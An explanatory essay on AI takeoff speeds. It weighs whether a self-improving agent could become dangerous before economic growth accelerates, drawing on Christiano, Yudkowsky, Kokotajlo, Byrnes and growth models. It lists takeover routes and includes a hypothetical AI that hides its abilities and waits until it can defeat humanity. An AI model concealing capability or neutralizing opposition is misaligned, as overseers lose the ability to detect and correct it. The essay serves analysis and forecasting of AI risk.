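# Fast AI takeoff before economic growth: whether a self-improving agent could become dangerous before GDP accelerates

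## The scenario and the dispute it belongs to

In writing on AI risk, takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level usefulness to far beyond it. People who expect a takeoff disagree about how long it would last and what the rest of the world would notice during it. In one scenario they argue over, an AI system that can act on its own is of little practical use for years. Then, within months or less, it becomes highly capable at almost everything, partly because it works on improving itself. At some point during this change, humanity loses its ability to prevent a catastrophe, while the world economy is still growing at its usual rate of about 3% a year. A government that had planned to act once AI sped up economic growth would act too late.

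The system in this scenario is an agent, which pursues goals over many steps by choosing and taking actions, while a plain chatbot only answers questions. An agent with a programming task, for instance, writes code, runs it, reads the error messages and tries again. Recursive self-improvement means AI helping to build better AI, which then helps to build still better AI. If that loop could keep accelerating without more chips or human researchers, the result would be a software intelligence explosion. That version matters most here because a loop that needs no new factories may have little visible effect on the economy. Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of the final goods and services that a country produces in a year, and gross world product is the total for the whole world.

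Daniel Kokotajlo, in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, uses "point of no return" for the time when people trying to reduce the risk from AI lose most of their ability to do so. That can be years before any machine holds power. In one of his examples, a superhuman agent is still safely confined, but nobody knows how to align it (to make its goals match what people intend), rival developers are about to build their own, and too little time remains to persuade them of the danger. In another, AI persuasion tools have damaged public reasoning so badly that no government can take the problem seriously. In the third, weak AI systems have already spread through the economy and are so profitable that political opposition blocks any slowdown. Growth has begun to pick up in that last case, so the definition doesn't require the point of no return to come before growth accelerates.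 Kokotajlo also allows that people might lose their influence gradually over several years, with no single date marking the loss.

### From Good to Bostrom

The statistician I. J. Good described runaway self-improvement in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The first such machine would therefore be "the last invention that man need ever make". According to organism.earth's collection of his quotations, Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century, but no one did. His argument does not depend on that date. It gives a reason to expect a feedback loop, but Good did not work out how fast the improvement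 would happen.

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs by how long it would take to get from human-level machine intelligence to radical superintelligence. A slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (AI Impacts, 2020) describes these classes as close to common usage. Since Bostrom's book, "fast takeoff" has loosened to mean any takeoff that leaves society little or no time to react to the intermediate systems, which can include one lasting months. Older texts call a fast takeoff FOOM.

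Bostrom's reasoning, as the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 6* summarises it, rests on a ratio:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve by effort. He expected effort to rise once AI reached human level, first because success attracts money and talent, and then because the AI would itself do much of the work. He called the point at which the AI does most of the work the "crossover". The guide gives an example of how far an ordinary firm is from crossover. If Google makes its search engine 10% faster and its staff spend 0.5% of their working hours searching, they save 0.05% of their time, and the next improvement arrives 1.0005 times as fast. This is a feedback loop, but its effect is too weak to notice. For the feedback to matter,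 the product has to do a large share of the work of improving itself, and software that does AI research is the obvious candidate.

### Output as a yardstick

Bostrom classifies takeoffs by how long a change in machine intelligence takes, but machine intelligence has no agreed unit. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed measuring world output instead. He defined a takeoff as slow if world output doubles within some four-year interval that ends before the first one-year doubling begins. He expected the same pattern at lower growth rates, with an eight-year doubling before a two-year one.

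Output that doubles in eight years grows about 9% a year. Doubling in four years requires about 19% a year, and doubling in one year requires 100%. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* gives the current doubling time of world output as roughly 25 years, which is a little under 3% a year. So Christiano claims that the world will spend several years growing at rates without modern precedent before it reaches rates like 100%.

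Christiano chose output as his measure because faster growth is a simple consequence of very powerful AI, and because he thought it a good indicator of the other consequences, including large military advantages. He mainly wanted to know what the world would look like just before the most powerful systems arrive. He thought weaker systems would already have transformed it, so that people would be making decisions about advanced AI in a world where "everything is already going crazy". On the rival view, that world looks much like 2018, except that somebody is about to gain a decisive advantage over everyone else. His basic argument is that a worse version of a thing is easier to build than a good one, and that a somewhat worse version of a very powerful AI would have almost as large an effect. He held this view with moderate confidence, and according to Astral Codex Ten he still put about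 a one-in-three chance on a fast takeoff. Eliezer Yudkowsky, his main opponent, said in their debate (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021) that he expects world GDP to stay on trend until the world abruptly ends.

Much safety planning depends on who is right. Astral Codex Ten points out that under a slow takeoff, researchers can test systems slightly below human level and governments have time to be persuaded. There may also be warning shots, smaller failures that people could learn from before an irreversible one. Under a fast takeoff, researchers must prepare the technical solutions beforehand, without trial and error.

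Christiano's word "slow" has misled many readers, because he uses it to describe a smooth takeoff, which can still be short. *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* objects to the term because a smooth takeoff might well take less calendar time than a jumpy one.

*A slow takeoff might still look fast* identifies another, less obvious flaw in the yardstick. Steady AI progress can fail to count as a slow takeoff, because a small sector barely affects total growth until it is nearly as large as the rest of the economy. In an invented example, AI accounts for 1% of world output and grows fivefold every year, while the other 99% grows by 3%. Total growth is then 7% in the first year, 22% in the second, 79% in the third and over 200% in the fourth. The first one-year doubling begins early in the third year, and output has risen by only about half over the four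 years before it. By Christiano's definition this takeoff is not slow, although the AI sector's growth rate never changed. A sudden acceleration in GDP is therefore poor evidence that AI capability jumped suddenly.

### Kokotajlo's two lags

Kokotajlo made the fullest case against using GDP as a yardstick in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* (December 2020). He considers whether space mining, fusion power or 3D printing could speed up world economic growth, and thinks none of them is likely to within about twenty years. If growth does accelerate, he argues, AI will probably be the cause, and the acceleration will come some time after the AI capabilities that produce it. An AI-induced point of no return would also result from AI capabilities, perhaps different ones, and would come after its own delay. On this view, using GDP to predict AI is like extrapolating global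 temperatures to predict how much fossil fuel people will burn.

The order of the two events thus depends on four unknowns. Danger comes before growth if

(date of the dangerous capabilities) + (delay until the point of no return) < (date of the growth-producing capabilities) + (delay until growth accelerates).

The last of these delays is largely what economists call a diffusion lag, the time between when a technology becomes available and when it is used widely enough to show in output. Kokotajlo gives reasons why both terms on the right might be larger. To speed up the whole economy, AI has to take over many jobs, which requires it to be cheaper than the people who do them now. A single system that costs a million dollars a day to run could not do that, but it might be enough to serve as the power behind a political faction. Growth may also require new products, tests, factories and chip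 plants, while neutralizing the opposition to an unsafe AI may require only that the right officials keep ignoring a small group of worried researchers.

He concludes from this that the burden of proof lies with anyone who expects growth and the point of no return to arrive together, since that person must show both that the two sets of capabilities are closely linked and that the two delays are similar. This seems right, but the four unknowns show only that growth is an unreliable signal. The claim that danger comes first depends on the particular reasons about cost and factories, which are judgments of plausibility.

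Kokotajlo then lists nine routes by which a point of no return could precede growth, and the first is the scenario examined here. He suggests that all the strategically important skills may turn out to be closely related. AI would then go from doing nothing important, to doing everything "but badly and expensively", to doing everything well and cheaply. Growth would stay flat during the middle stage because employers have no reason to replace a worker with something both worse and more expensive. Christiano would object here because he thinks a poor and expensive version of general AI would have profitable uses, and would improve over years as those uses multiplied.

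The other eight routes are a political or military takeover by AI agents; an AI that only neutralizes the people who would resist it; a careless company or government that uses AI tools to win the argument about safety; a cold war in which great powers hoard the technology; persuasion tools that wreck collective reasoning; cheap means of destruction in the hands of AIs or people; research tools that improve so fast that they produce something dangerous before earlier inventions reach the market; and any route he had not thought of.

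The gap between danger and growth could be years long in several of these, but it is short in the first, the fast-takeoff route. Kokotajlo expected growth there to accelerate "(shortly) after" the point of no return, and remarked that one might as well count nanobots, hypothetical microscopic machines that could build things from molecules. So this route depends much less than the others on slow diffusion. GDP gives no warning because AI goes from useless to overwhelming too quickly for anybody to deploy the versions in between.

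He also argues that growth is a poor guide whether the important skills arrive together or separately. To the extent that they arrive together, the classic fast takeoff becomes more likely and growth is a silly thing to measure. To the extent that they arrive separately, the skills that move the economy may come before or after the dangerous ones. The second argument is weaker, because if the economic skills come first, growth could give years of warning.

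Kokotajlo considers the objection that there are far more ways to be economically useful than to cause a point of no return, so some acceleration in growth should come first. He answers that faster growth requires AI to automate an unusually large share of human tasks, say 30% (his illustration, not an estimate), and that by then it may well have automated enough of them to make at least one catastrophe possible. Much depends on whether AI first gains narrow capabilities, meaning skills useful for improving AI itself, or broad ones, which are useful across the economy. His argument needs the narrow ones to come first. In a 2026 interview, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, he complained that AI companies are automating their own jobs before everyone else's.

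In the 2020 essay he called an early point of no return "reasonably likely", but said that the arguments "aren't conclusive" and granted that growth could accelerate at the same time or years earlier. In the discussion that followed, he set the threshold for noticeable acceleration at about 9% growth a year. That rate doubles output in about eight years, the slowest doubling in Christiano's sequence. In a later retrospective he went further and said the point of no return would probably come first. According to him, Christiano still expected the opposite.

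### Two claims in one scenario

The scenario claims that AI capability jumps and that AI becomes dangerous before economic growth accelerates. People often accept or reject these claims together, but Kokotajlo wrote a story in which only the second is true. In it, AI improves over several years in full view, weaker systems earn large profits, smaller failures give plenty of warning, and many groups have comparable technology. But deploying AI around the world takes years, while a deceptive AI needs much less time to neutralize its opponents. The point of no return passes while growth is still 3%, and growth later jumps to 300% without a period at 30%.

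The reverse is also possible. Weaker AI could first raise world economic growth to 15% or 20% a year, and some new method might then produce an abrupt leap to superintelligence. The leap would still be sudden, but people would already have had a warning from the rapid growth.

In a companion story by Kokotajlo, a government takes over the country's large computing centres and builds a human-level AI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. It soon passes the point of no return, but it is too expensive and too restricted to transform the economy quickly, so output doubles over four years before it doubles in one. By Christiano's output-based definition, this takeoff is slow, even though the point of no return came quickly. Kokotajlo would rather define slowness by conditions before the point of no return: whether there are warning shots, how varied the AI systems are, how alarmed people have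 become, how many projects share the lead, and how strange the world already is. His definition is closer to what matters for safety but much harder to measure, a drawback he openly accepts.

Neither of the two claims entails the other, but they often appear together because both become more likely if software can improve itself without new hardware, and both lose support if it cannot. The researcher Ajeya Cotra brings out this connection in a more recent essay on the blog Planned Obsolescence. She compares views of takeoff by how fast physical technology would advance once AI can do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers. On the classic fast view, AI that fully automates AI research becomes unfathomably superhuman within months. Batteries, robots and materials improve little in that time, and then centuries' worth of inventions arrive in months, weeks or days. On the slow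 view, there is also a feedback loop of AI improving AI, but it cannot close until machines have automated the physical side of the AI industry as well, so visible changes come earlier. She suspects that many sceptics expect no takeoff at all.

The evidence relevant to whether takeoff would be sudden is whether AI skills have arrived together or one at a time, whether measured progress has departed abruptly from its trend, how often past technologies jumped, and whether additional research effort on AI software yields enough improvement to sustain acceleration on a fixed stock of chips. The evidence relevant to whether danger would come before growth is how long new technologies take to affect output, whether AI companies automate their own research before other work, and whether agents can already do harmful things that their developers fail to prevent while growth remains ordinary. Flat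 GDP alone is consistent with weak AI, with strong AI that is not widely used, and with the last months before a fast takeoff.

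## Arguments over whether capability could jump

Paul Christiano argues that a jump is unlikely because someone would probably have built a weaker but still very valuable AI first. If a company could raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier another company could almost certainly have raised half as much, trained an AI that merely transformed the economy, and made enormous profits in the meantime. Likewise, a state that could use AI to win an overwhelming military advantage could have gained a large one sooner, for less money. A jump requires everyone to have passed up these opportunities, and Christiano thinks investors and governments rarely do so when the rewards are this large.

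Christiano applies the same reasoning to self-improvement. In an online exchange with Eliezer Yudkowsky (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), he argued that if the final system could improve itself explosively in a day, some system years earlier could have done so in a month, and the explosion would have begun then. AI would therefore overtake human AI researchers when it was about as fast as they were. In his illustration, progress is very fast by ordinary standards but never jumps. AI first doubles the speed of the whole research field, then doubles it again perhaps six months later, and again three months after that.

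The argument assumes that a technology that falls slightly short still does a good part of what the finished version does, and that at every stage enough people are trying to build and sell the best version available. Yudkowsky rejected both assumptions.

### A precursor with 95% of the technology

Yudkowsky agrees that every powerful technology has precursors, but he denies that a precursor with 95% of the technology must have even 10% of the impact. He argues that technology has to turn into ability, and ability into effects on the world, and that either conversion can be abrupt. He points out that no cryptocurrency with nearly all of Bitcoin's ideas and a tenth of its transactions appeared a year before Bitcoin, and that the Wright brothers' earlier prototypes were not aircraft that flew 80% slower.

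Yudkowsky's clearest example is the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite assembled in a squash court at the University of Chicago. Each nucleus that splits releases neutrons, which can split further nuclei. The multiplication factor is the number of neutrons in one generation divided by the number in the generation before. A thousand neutrons die out within 10,000 generations if the factor is 0.999 but grow to about 22 million if it is 1.001, even though the two piles are almost identical. He says an almost-critical pile did exist, about an hour before the critical one.

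This shows that Christiano's inference can fail, since a smooth change in design can produce an abrupt change in output, but it doesn't show that AI is like a reactor. A reactor below the critical point produces no useful power, whereas people pay for AI systems well short of human ability. *AGI is not a milestone* calls nuclear weapons an "anti-analogy" for artificial general intelligence (AGI, AI that matches people across most intellectual work). It argues that capability is different from power and that an AI's effects depend heavily on the environment people build around it, so there is no critical point beyond which people cannot stay in control. This is a good reply where people decide what a system is allowed to access, but it is weaker for an agent that can alter its own surroundings, which is the case Yudkowsky has in mind.

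AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat a world champion at the board game Go in 2016, is a closer comparison because it is AI. Yudkowsky said it contained very little that was new relative to earlier AI technology, yet it broke the trend in Go performance. Christiano attributed the break to money. A single programmer had written most of Zen, one of the strongest earlier Go programs, and then a large company assigned a whole team to the problem. He guessed that if playing strength were plotted against research spending as well as time, the jump would look like a few years of ordinary progress. He thought nobody could produce a similar jump with AGI, because by then a newcomer would be competing with an industry that had already spent trillions of dollars.

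The disagreement about AlphaGo is mostly about how many others will be pursuing the approach that leads to AGI. Yudkowsky replied that a field can be crowded while almost nobody is working on the approach that matters. Companies were spending billions on better software when AlphaGo appeared, but no other team of about fifteen people with a large company's computers was building anything like it. Similarly, total spending on travelling machines far exceeded what the Wright brothers spent on theirs. Somebody might put $1 billion into the approach that leads to AGI before anyone else has put in $100 million, even if the rest of the industry is spending trillions on something slightly different.

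Christiano said he would move towards Yudkowsky's position under certain conditions. One was that spending jumped from $100 billion over the whole history of the field to $1 trillion in a single year. Another was that people long refused to use AI in AI research, for reasons unrelated to what AI could do, and then suddenly changed their minds. In that case he thought a very fast takeoff "very likely", because all the unused ability would be put to use at once.

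Companies now spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI, up from the roughly $10 billion Christiano estimated for AI research in 2021. This is moderate evidence for Christiano's view, because he predicted a rapid rise and Yudkowsky's view gave no particular reason to expect one. But most of the money has gone into one family of methods, and an approach outside that family could still be as neglected as Go was in 2014.

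AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* starts from the general record of technology. It measures a jump by how many years the same gain would have taken at the old rate of progress. Large jumps are very rare by that measure. AI Impacts found no convincing argument that one is more likely in AI than in technology in general, though it considers the question open. Yudkowsky would object to the starting point. He complained that Christiano's essay treats smooth progress as the default and then only has to show that each argument for a jump might be wrong. An essay that took fast takeoff as its default could dismiss the arguments for slow takeoff in the same way.

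### Chimpanzees and humans

Yudkowsky's most frequent example is the gap between chimpanzees and humans. Chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human "brain tech", in his phrase, but far less than 10% of the human effect on the planet. Astral Codex Ten notes that the steps from rhesus monkey to chimpanzee and from chimpanzee to human each roughly quadrupled the number of neurons, but only the second led to mathematics and spacecraft. That second step took about seven million of the roughly 500 million years since complex animals became common. If AI research, which began in the mid-1950s, kept to the same proportions, about a year would separate chimpanzee-level from human-level AI, which is much too short for a four-year doubling of world output. Astral Codex Ten calls the comparison "very very unlikely and forced", which seems right.

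Christiano replies that natural selection favoured chimpanzees that survived and reproduced, not ones that were useful. Skill at technology, science or passing on culture contributed little to a chimpanzee's survival or reproduction, so a simple change that would have made chimpanzees far better inventors could go unused for millions of years. Astral Codex Ten compares this to a company that designs brilliant products but has forgotten to set up a sales department. When the company finally hires salespeople, sales go from almost nothing to millions overnight, but only because it had overlooked something obvious for so long. AI developers want useful products from the start, so Christiano expects them to pick up such gains as soon as they are available.

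A contributor to *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals) that would make them much better at accumulating culture?* defends and refines this reply, arguing that it depends on what engineers and natural selection optimize for, not on engineers being better optimizers. Selection rewards only immediate gains in fitness, and a little more capacity for culture brings an animal few of those. But a developer can benefit immediately from making a product a little more useful.

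Yudkowsky answered that natural selection never optimized humans for nuclear engineering either. It favoured people who could chip handaxes and outwit one another, and the resulting brains could also build reactors. He argued that chimpanzees are useless for such work because they lack general intelligence, and a reactor draws on too many unfamiliar subjects for selection to have prepared an animal for each. Because only a modest number of genetic changes separates humans from chimpanzees, he concluded that some small change to a chimpanzee-like design must bring a very wide range of skills all at once. In his view, this is a fact about possible minds that holds regardless of who searches for them or why.

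Yudkowsky accepted that the path should look at least somewhat different when people aim directly at generality, but he thought Christiano concluded too much from that difference. Christiano's forecast requires an AI general enough to double the world economy in four years but not general enough to build a much better AI, and it requires that nobody find anything better during those four years. Yudkowsky saw no reason to expect this sequence, and complained that nobody had described such a system concretely.

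Neither argument fully answers the other. The human case is good evidence that a small change in design can add many abilities. Christiano explains why evolution might have left such a change unused for so long, but a developer who wants a useful product may still lack the idea needed to build it. However, natural selection works by small steps, and each step usually has to increase the number of offspring, so partial versions of the human brain were probably useful too. If partial versions of AI designs also work, developers should find them, and some should be worth selling.

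*Continuing the takeoffs debate* criticises Christiano's reply in detail, but these criticisms moved its author only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff. It also points out that the continuous takeoff Christiano expects is much faster than any mainstream view predicts. Astral Codex Ten was persuaded that the chimpanzee example should not be given much weight. That seems fair, since it is a single case and nobody knows how closely the search for AI designs resembles evolution.

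### Thresholds in the world

Even if AI capability rises smoothly, its effects may not, because laws and institutions that can hold back a limited system may be unable to hold back a powerful one. Yudkowsky's favourite example is vaccines, which scientists can already design in about a day. Trials, approval and manufacture take nearly all the remaining time, so an AI that did the design in an hour would change almost nothing. Flawless machine translation would leave most barriers to trade and hiring abroad in place, since few of them involve language. He says governments could already raise output enormously by opening borders and allowing more housing, but they choose not to.

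So he expects output to stay close to its trend until some system can act without anyone's permission. He wrote that his main expectation is that growth "stays at 5%/year" and then everyone dies within seconds. (Christiano told him that the actual rate was 3 or 4%.) In this scenario, annual growth never reaches 30%, let alone 3,000%, because nobody is left to run an economy.

Concealment could produce another threshold. An AI that can hide 95% of what its actions mean from its operators still has a strong reason not to try anything, since the other 5% might give it away. That reason disappears once it can hide everything, so a small gain in ability could completely change its behaviour. Astral Codex Ten gives an example in IQ points, which should not be taken literally for machines. In it, an AI has an IQ of 200 that doubles every six months, and it believes it needs 800 to build a weapon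 that would defeat humanity. Its best plan is to wait a year and seem less able than it is. Observers would see disappointing progress and then a catastrophe. Developers might also keep quiet about a prototype that was powerful enough to attract unwelcome attention but not yet powerful enough for their plans.

Christiano made the same kind of argument about deployment as about capability. Weak AI spreads slowly and very powerful AI would spread quickly, so there should be AI in between that spreads at a moderate pace. When Yudkowsky asked what such systems could improve, given that regulation accounts for much of the cost of aircraft, medicine and houses, Christiano listed factories, solar panels, robots, semiconductors, mining equipment and power lines. He said some governments would forbid the expansion, but probably not all of them would. Yudkowsky replied that developed countries reject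 open borders almost uniformly, without anyone having organised it.

Christiano seems to have the stronger argument on this point. A country that banned AI-run factories while its rivals built them would fall behind militarily and economically, whereas governments face no comparable pressure to open their borders. Much of the early demand is also for software and data centres, which need fewer permits than drugs or housing. Yudkowsky himself expected lightly regulated products to do well, and thought AI companions might be a hundred-billion-dollar industry within ten years.

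The argument about institutions does not require a jump in capability, so it supports only the claim that danger comes before growth. By the end of the exchange, Christiano had concluded that Yudkowsky thought someone might come from nowhere with a model that ended the world, but did not really expect anyone to do so with a hugely profitable one. Most of the economic record is therefore weak evidence for or against Yudkowsky's position.

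Christiano and Yudkowsky looked for a bet on their disagreement and nearly failed to find one. Christiano proposed betting that AI would produce a year of 10% growth in world output before any catastrophe, which he thought very likely. Yudkowsky said that his view did not rule this out, but that 10% growth clearly due to AI would look much more like Christiano's forecast coming true. They did not settle on a test that could prove Yudkowsky right while there was still time to act on the result. He expects the decisive discovery to come shortly before the catastrophe, perhaps only six months before it in some of the cases he described.

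### Whether the important skills arrive together

In his fork argument, Kokotajlo tries to avoid having to settle any of this by claiming that GDP is a poor guide whether the important skills arrive together or separately.

If AI's skills all arrive together, the amount of warning depends on how long AI can do everything but only "badly and expensively". Suppose such a system first costs 100 times as much as a human worker. If the cost falls tenfold a year, it takes two years to reach human wages, and customers with valuable or urgent problems will pay for it in the meantime. If the cost falls tenfold a month, it takes two months, and few customers have time to start buying it. Skills arrive together in both cases, but only the second is a fast takeoff. The claim that skills arriving together would give little warning therefore needs a separate assumption of rapid improvement, and the usual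 reason for making it is a software intelligence explosion.

If the skills arrive separately, the case that AI could become dangerous before growth speeds up depends heavily on Kokotajlo's reply that an AI able to do enough tasks to speed up growth, say 30%, may already be able to cause some catastrophe. The strength of this reply depends on how many kinds of catastrophe are possible and how many tasks each requires. As a rough illustration, suppose AI masters tasks in random order and growth speeds up once it has mastered 30% of them. If a catastrophe requires three particular tasks, the chance that AI has mastered all three by then is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or about 3%. With 25 unrelated catastrophes like this, the chance that at least one has become possible is about 50%. If each requires five tasks instead of three, that chance falls to about 6%.

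All of these numbers are invented, and AI will not acquire skills in a random order. The chance rises steeply if the skills needed for a particular catastrophe are closely related, so that an AI with one usually has the others. It also rises if developers automate programming and AI research before other work. It falls if takeover depends on the skills that AI acquires last, such as managing a complicated plan for months despite human opposition. Kokotajlo's reply therefore shows that danger could well come first, but gives no strong reason to think that it would. He claimed only that the idea "doesn't seem crazy".

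He also notes that dozens of actors can already cause an existential catastrophe, while none can accelerate world growth. Destruction has so far been easier than making the whole economy grow faster, and the same might be true for AI. But a takeover is harder than destruction, because the AI or its backers have to be able to run things afterwards.

Kokotajlo granted that large commercial uses of AI might come before the point of no return. He thought the market value of the leading AI projects would be a significantly better indicator than GDP, since investors can react to a profitable technology years before it shows up in output. Yudkowsky was more skeptical of valuations. He told Christiano that Tesla and Bitcoin had both soared without much effect on housing or steel production. His examples partly support Kokotajlo's preference, because a sector's value rose a great deal while GDP hardly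 moved. They also show that a high price doesn't necessarily mean the technology is about to transform anything.

### One system or many

Before Christiano took up the gradual view, its main defender was the economist Robin Hanson, who debated Yudkowsky in 2008. According to Astral Codex Ten, Hanson expected AI to resemble the Industrial Revolution. Many people would invent many things over decades, each invention would make others possible, and no single moment would count as the arrival of AI. He thought the first human-level AIs would be scanned and uploaded human brains. Yudkowsky expected that once researchers had built something like a human mind, more computing power and the AI's own abilities would make it superintelligent in a few hours to a few years, depending on when one started counting.

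Whether AI will be one system or many is a separate question from how fast it will improve, but the two are connected. If useful AI consists of thousands of specialised programs, each with its own data and engineers, a breakthrough in one does not improve the others, and no single project can get far ahead of the rest of the world. But if one design can learn everything, a project that improves it will improve its performance on every task.

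Yudkowsky believes events have gone against Hanson. In 2021 he cited AlphaGo, the protein-folding program AlphaFold 2 and the language model GPT-3, which could attempt many kinds of writing task without being designed separately for each. He said reality had turned out even further from Hanson's view than his own view was. Christiano thought Yudkowsky's views, so far as they implied any predictions about 2015 to 2020, had been "much more wrong than right". Their disagreement about the record was hard to resolve because Yudkowsky had made so few definite predictions. Asked about Codex, OpenAI's new programming model, he said he would have no right to be very surprised if it stagnated for five years, or if it improved so much in two that programmers everywhere adopted it. Christiano expected it to earn less than $10 million a year at first and then to double in value every year. He also expected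 a long series of poor coding assistants, each slightly better than the last, to speed up programming considerably before anything drastic happened.

Coding assistants improved through years of public releases, and programmers adopted them widely. This matches the pattern Christiano described, although his yearly doubling now looks too cautious. Yudkowsky was closer than Hanson on generality, since a single language model writes programs, translates, summarises contracts and answers medical questions. But several competing companies developed that generality over successive versions, and hundreds of millions of people used the intermediate ones. This history does not fit the classic story of one obscure project that goes from useless to overwhelming.

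### A different algorithm

In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), the researcher Steven Byrnes accepts most of this history but still expects a jump. He thinks language models will never become superintelligent, whatever further training or tools developers add. He expects someone to eventually find a different kind of algorithm that needs far less computing power, and thinks language models will turn out to have been a detour. He acknowledges that nearly all AI safety researchers now disagree.

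Byrnes bases his argument on the human brain. The cortex, its folded outer layer, consists of about 100 million similar units, and Byrnes regards it as roughly one learning algorithm repeated many times, which starts out knowing almost nothing. He argues that the algorithm can't be very complicated, because the full human genome has only about 25,000 genes and has to specify the rest of the body too. Yet humans invented farming, science and computers without any change to the brain's design. Byrnes concludes that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence", that language models lack it, and that neuroscientists have not yet worked out what it is.

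Byrnes therefore expects that AI will learn new skills without a separate research project for each use. Many economists expect people to do those projects, and many AI researchers expect AI to take them over. A person can learn to operate an unfamiliar remote-controlled robot within hours without being redesigned, and Byrnes expects a brain-like AI to learn to run a factory or a company in the same way.

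Byrnes's estimates follow from this, though he presents them as guesses. Once the new kind of AI does anything impressive, he guesses that it would reach superintelligence after 0 to 30 person-years of further research. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which language models lead to superintelligence, shows the same progress taking millions of person-years. Byrnes thinks a single gaming graphics card might be enough to train a human-level system, using a thousandth of the computation that developers used for the largest language models in 2022. The AI might go from "basically useless" to vastly superhuman in two years or much less. During that time, the company that built it would probably not deploy it commercially and would hardly use it even internally.

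Byrnes's account does not require recursive self-improvement, which separates him from both Yudkowsky and Christiano. He argues that by the time an AI is excellent at AI research, it has the general competence that makes it excellent at everything else, so the disputed part of the takeoff is already over. Self-improvement would only shorten an already short period. If he is right, capability would jump, and danger would come before economic growth because nobody would have had time to commercialize the technology.

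Byrnes admits that sudden breakthroughs are rare in technologies where large profits are available. His exceptions include Bitcoin and wheels on suitcases, which people could have invented decades earlier. He also mentions the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that carried a million-dollar prize and was still unsolved when he wrote, after more than 160 years of attempts. A strong incentive does not guarantee a quick solution, and the solution may look simple afterwards. But his prediction that language models would remain research aids, comparable to search engines and programming libraries, now looks wrong.

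This matters for Byrnes's argument because AI systems of the current kind might become capable enough researchers to find the new algorithm themselves. Byrnes doubted they would, and said he might not care if they did, since his concern was with what came afterwards. But it makes a large difference to how much warning people would get. By the time AI can invent a new kind of AI, very capable AI will already have been at work, and governments and companies will have had some reason to prepare, whether or not GDP growth has accelerated.

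Christiano's original argument also applies to new algorithms. The first version of a brain-like system would probably be inefficient, and might need a thousand times more computation than the refined one. Companies could run this version in the enormous data centres they have already built for language models, and put it to work well before anybody could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. They might also combine it with language models and get part of the benefit early. Even a simple idea can be slow to develop. The core of a language model can be described in a few pages, but getting from the first language models to the present ones took years of engineering and several generations of hardware.

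In reply to this last point, Byrnes argues that language models become useful early because they imitate human text, and so start with many human skills. A system that learns from its own experience has to build those skills from nothing, and most of that work may be over by the time it can do anything that language models cannot. If so, the period in which it can do something new but is still mediocre could be very short. This is plausible for a system that uses no human text, but it is less clear why developers competing for customers would build one, when the text is available and has worked so well.

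The years of public progress in language models are strong evidence against the idea that the first AI with broad abilities would already be overwhelming, and against the expectation that a small group would build it while the rest of the world paid no attention. They are weaker evidence against Byrnes, who knew of this progress when he wrote in 2025 and allowed for it. His theory is compatible with either slow or fast improvement in language models, as long as they stop short of superintelligence, so their gradual improvement can hardly refute it and can't support it either. Continued success by language models at things he thought they couldn't do would weaken his theory. His own example was founding a company and growing it to a billion dollars a year in revenue without human help.

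The same history does not rule out a jump that starts from language models. They improved gradually while people did nearly all of the research and companies kept adding chips. When AI does the research, progress could remain gradual, or it could speed up sharply without a new kind of algorithm or new hardware. The outcome depends on how much further improvement each improvement in AI makes possible.

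## Mathematical models of self-improvement

Models of a software intelligence explosion usually describe a single loop. AI systems do research on AI, some of which makes the software more efficient, so the same work needs less computation. A company with a fixed stock of chips can then run more AI researchers, or better ones, and these do more research in the next round. But each round uses up some of the easier ideas, so the next improvement takes more work to find. Progress speeds up or slows down depending on which effect is larger.

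### The Jones equation

Most of the models use an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain technological progress in whole economies. For AI software it becomes

dA/dt = δ × R^λ × A^(1 − β)

Here A is the efficiency of the software, and dA/dt is how fast it improves. One way to measure A is by how much computation a developer needs to train a model as good as GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. Better algorithms have since cut that amount by a factor of 700, according to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026).

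R is research effort, roughly the number of researchers at work, and δ is a constant that sets the overall pace. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, allows for duplicated work. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress if λ is 1, but makes it only about 1.4 times as fast if λ is 0.5. The exponent β is above zero, and the larger it is, the faster new ideas become harder to find. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives two examples of easy gains that AI researchers have already used up: removing duplicated text from training data, and balancing the size of a model against the amount of data it learns from.

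Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of efficiency:

(dA/dt) / A = δ × R^λ / A^β

This model is Bostrom's ratio of optimization power to recalcitrance, with exponents added. If the number of researchers stays the same, optimization power is constant while recalcitrance keeps rising, so growth slows. On this account, AI software has kept improving at a steady rate because companies kept adding researchers.

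AI researchers change the top of the fraction. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, C. Doubling the software's efficiency lets the same chips do twice as much work, so the amount of AI labour is C × A. The philosopher Toby Ord puts this in place of R. His derivation, as Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, sets it out, gives

dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1 + λ − β)

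The growth rate is now proportional to A^(λ − β), so it rises with efficiency if λ is larger than β and falls if λ is smaller. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, express this condition using the return to research, r = λ/β, which is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. If r is above 1, each doubling of effort produces more than enough extra AI labour for the next doubling, and progress accelerates. If r equals 1, progress continues at a constant exponential rate, and if r is below 1, it slows down.

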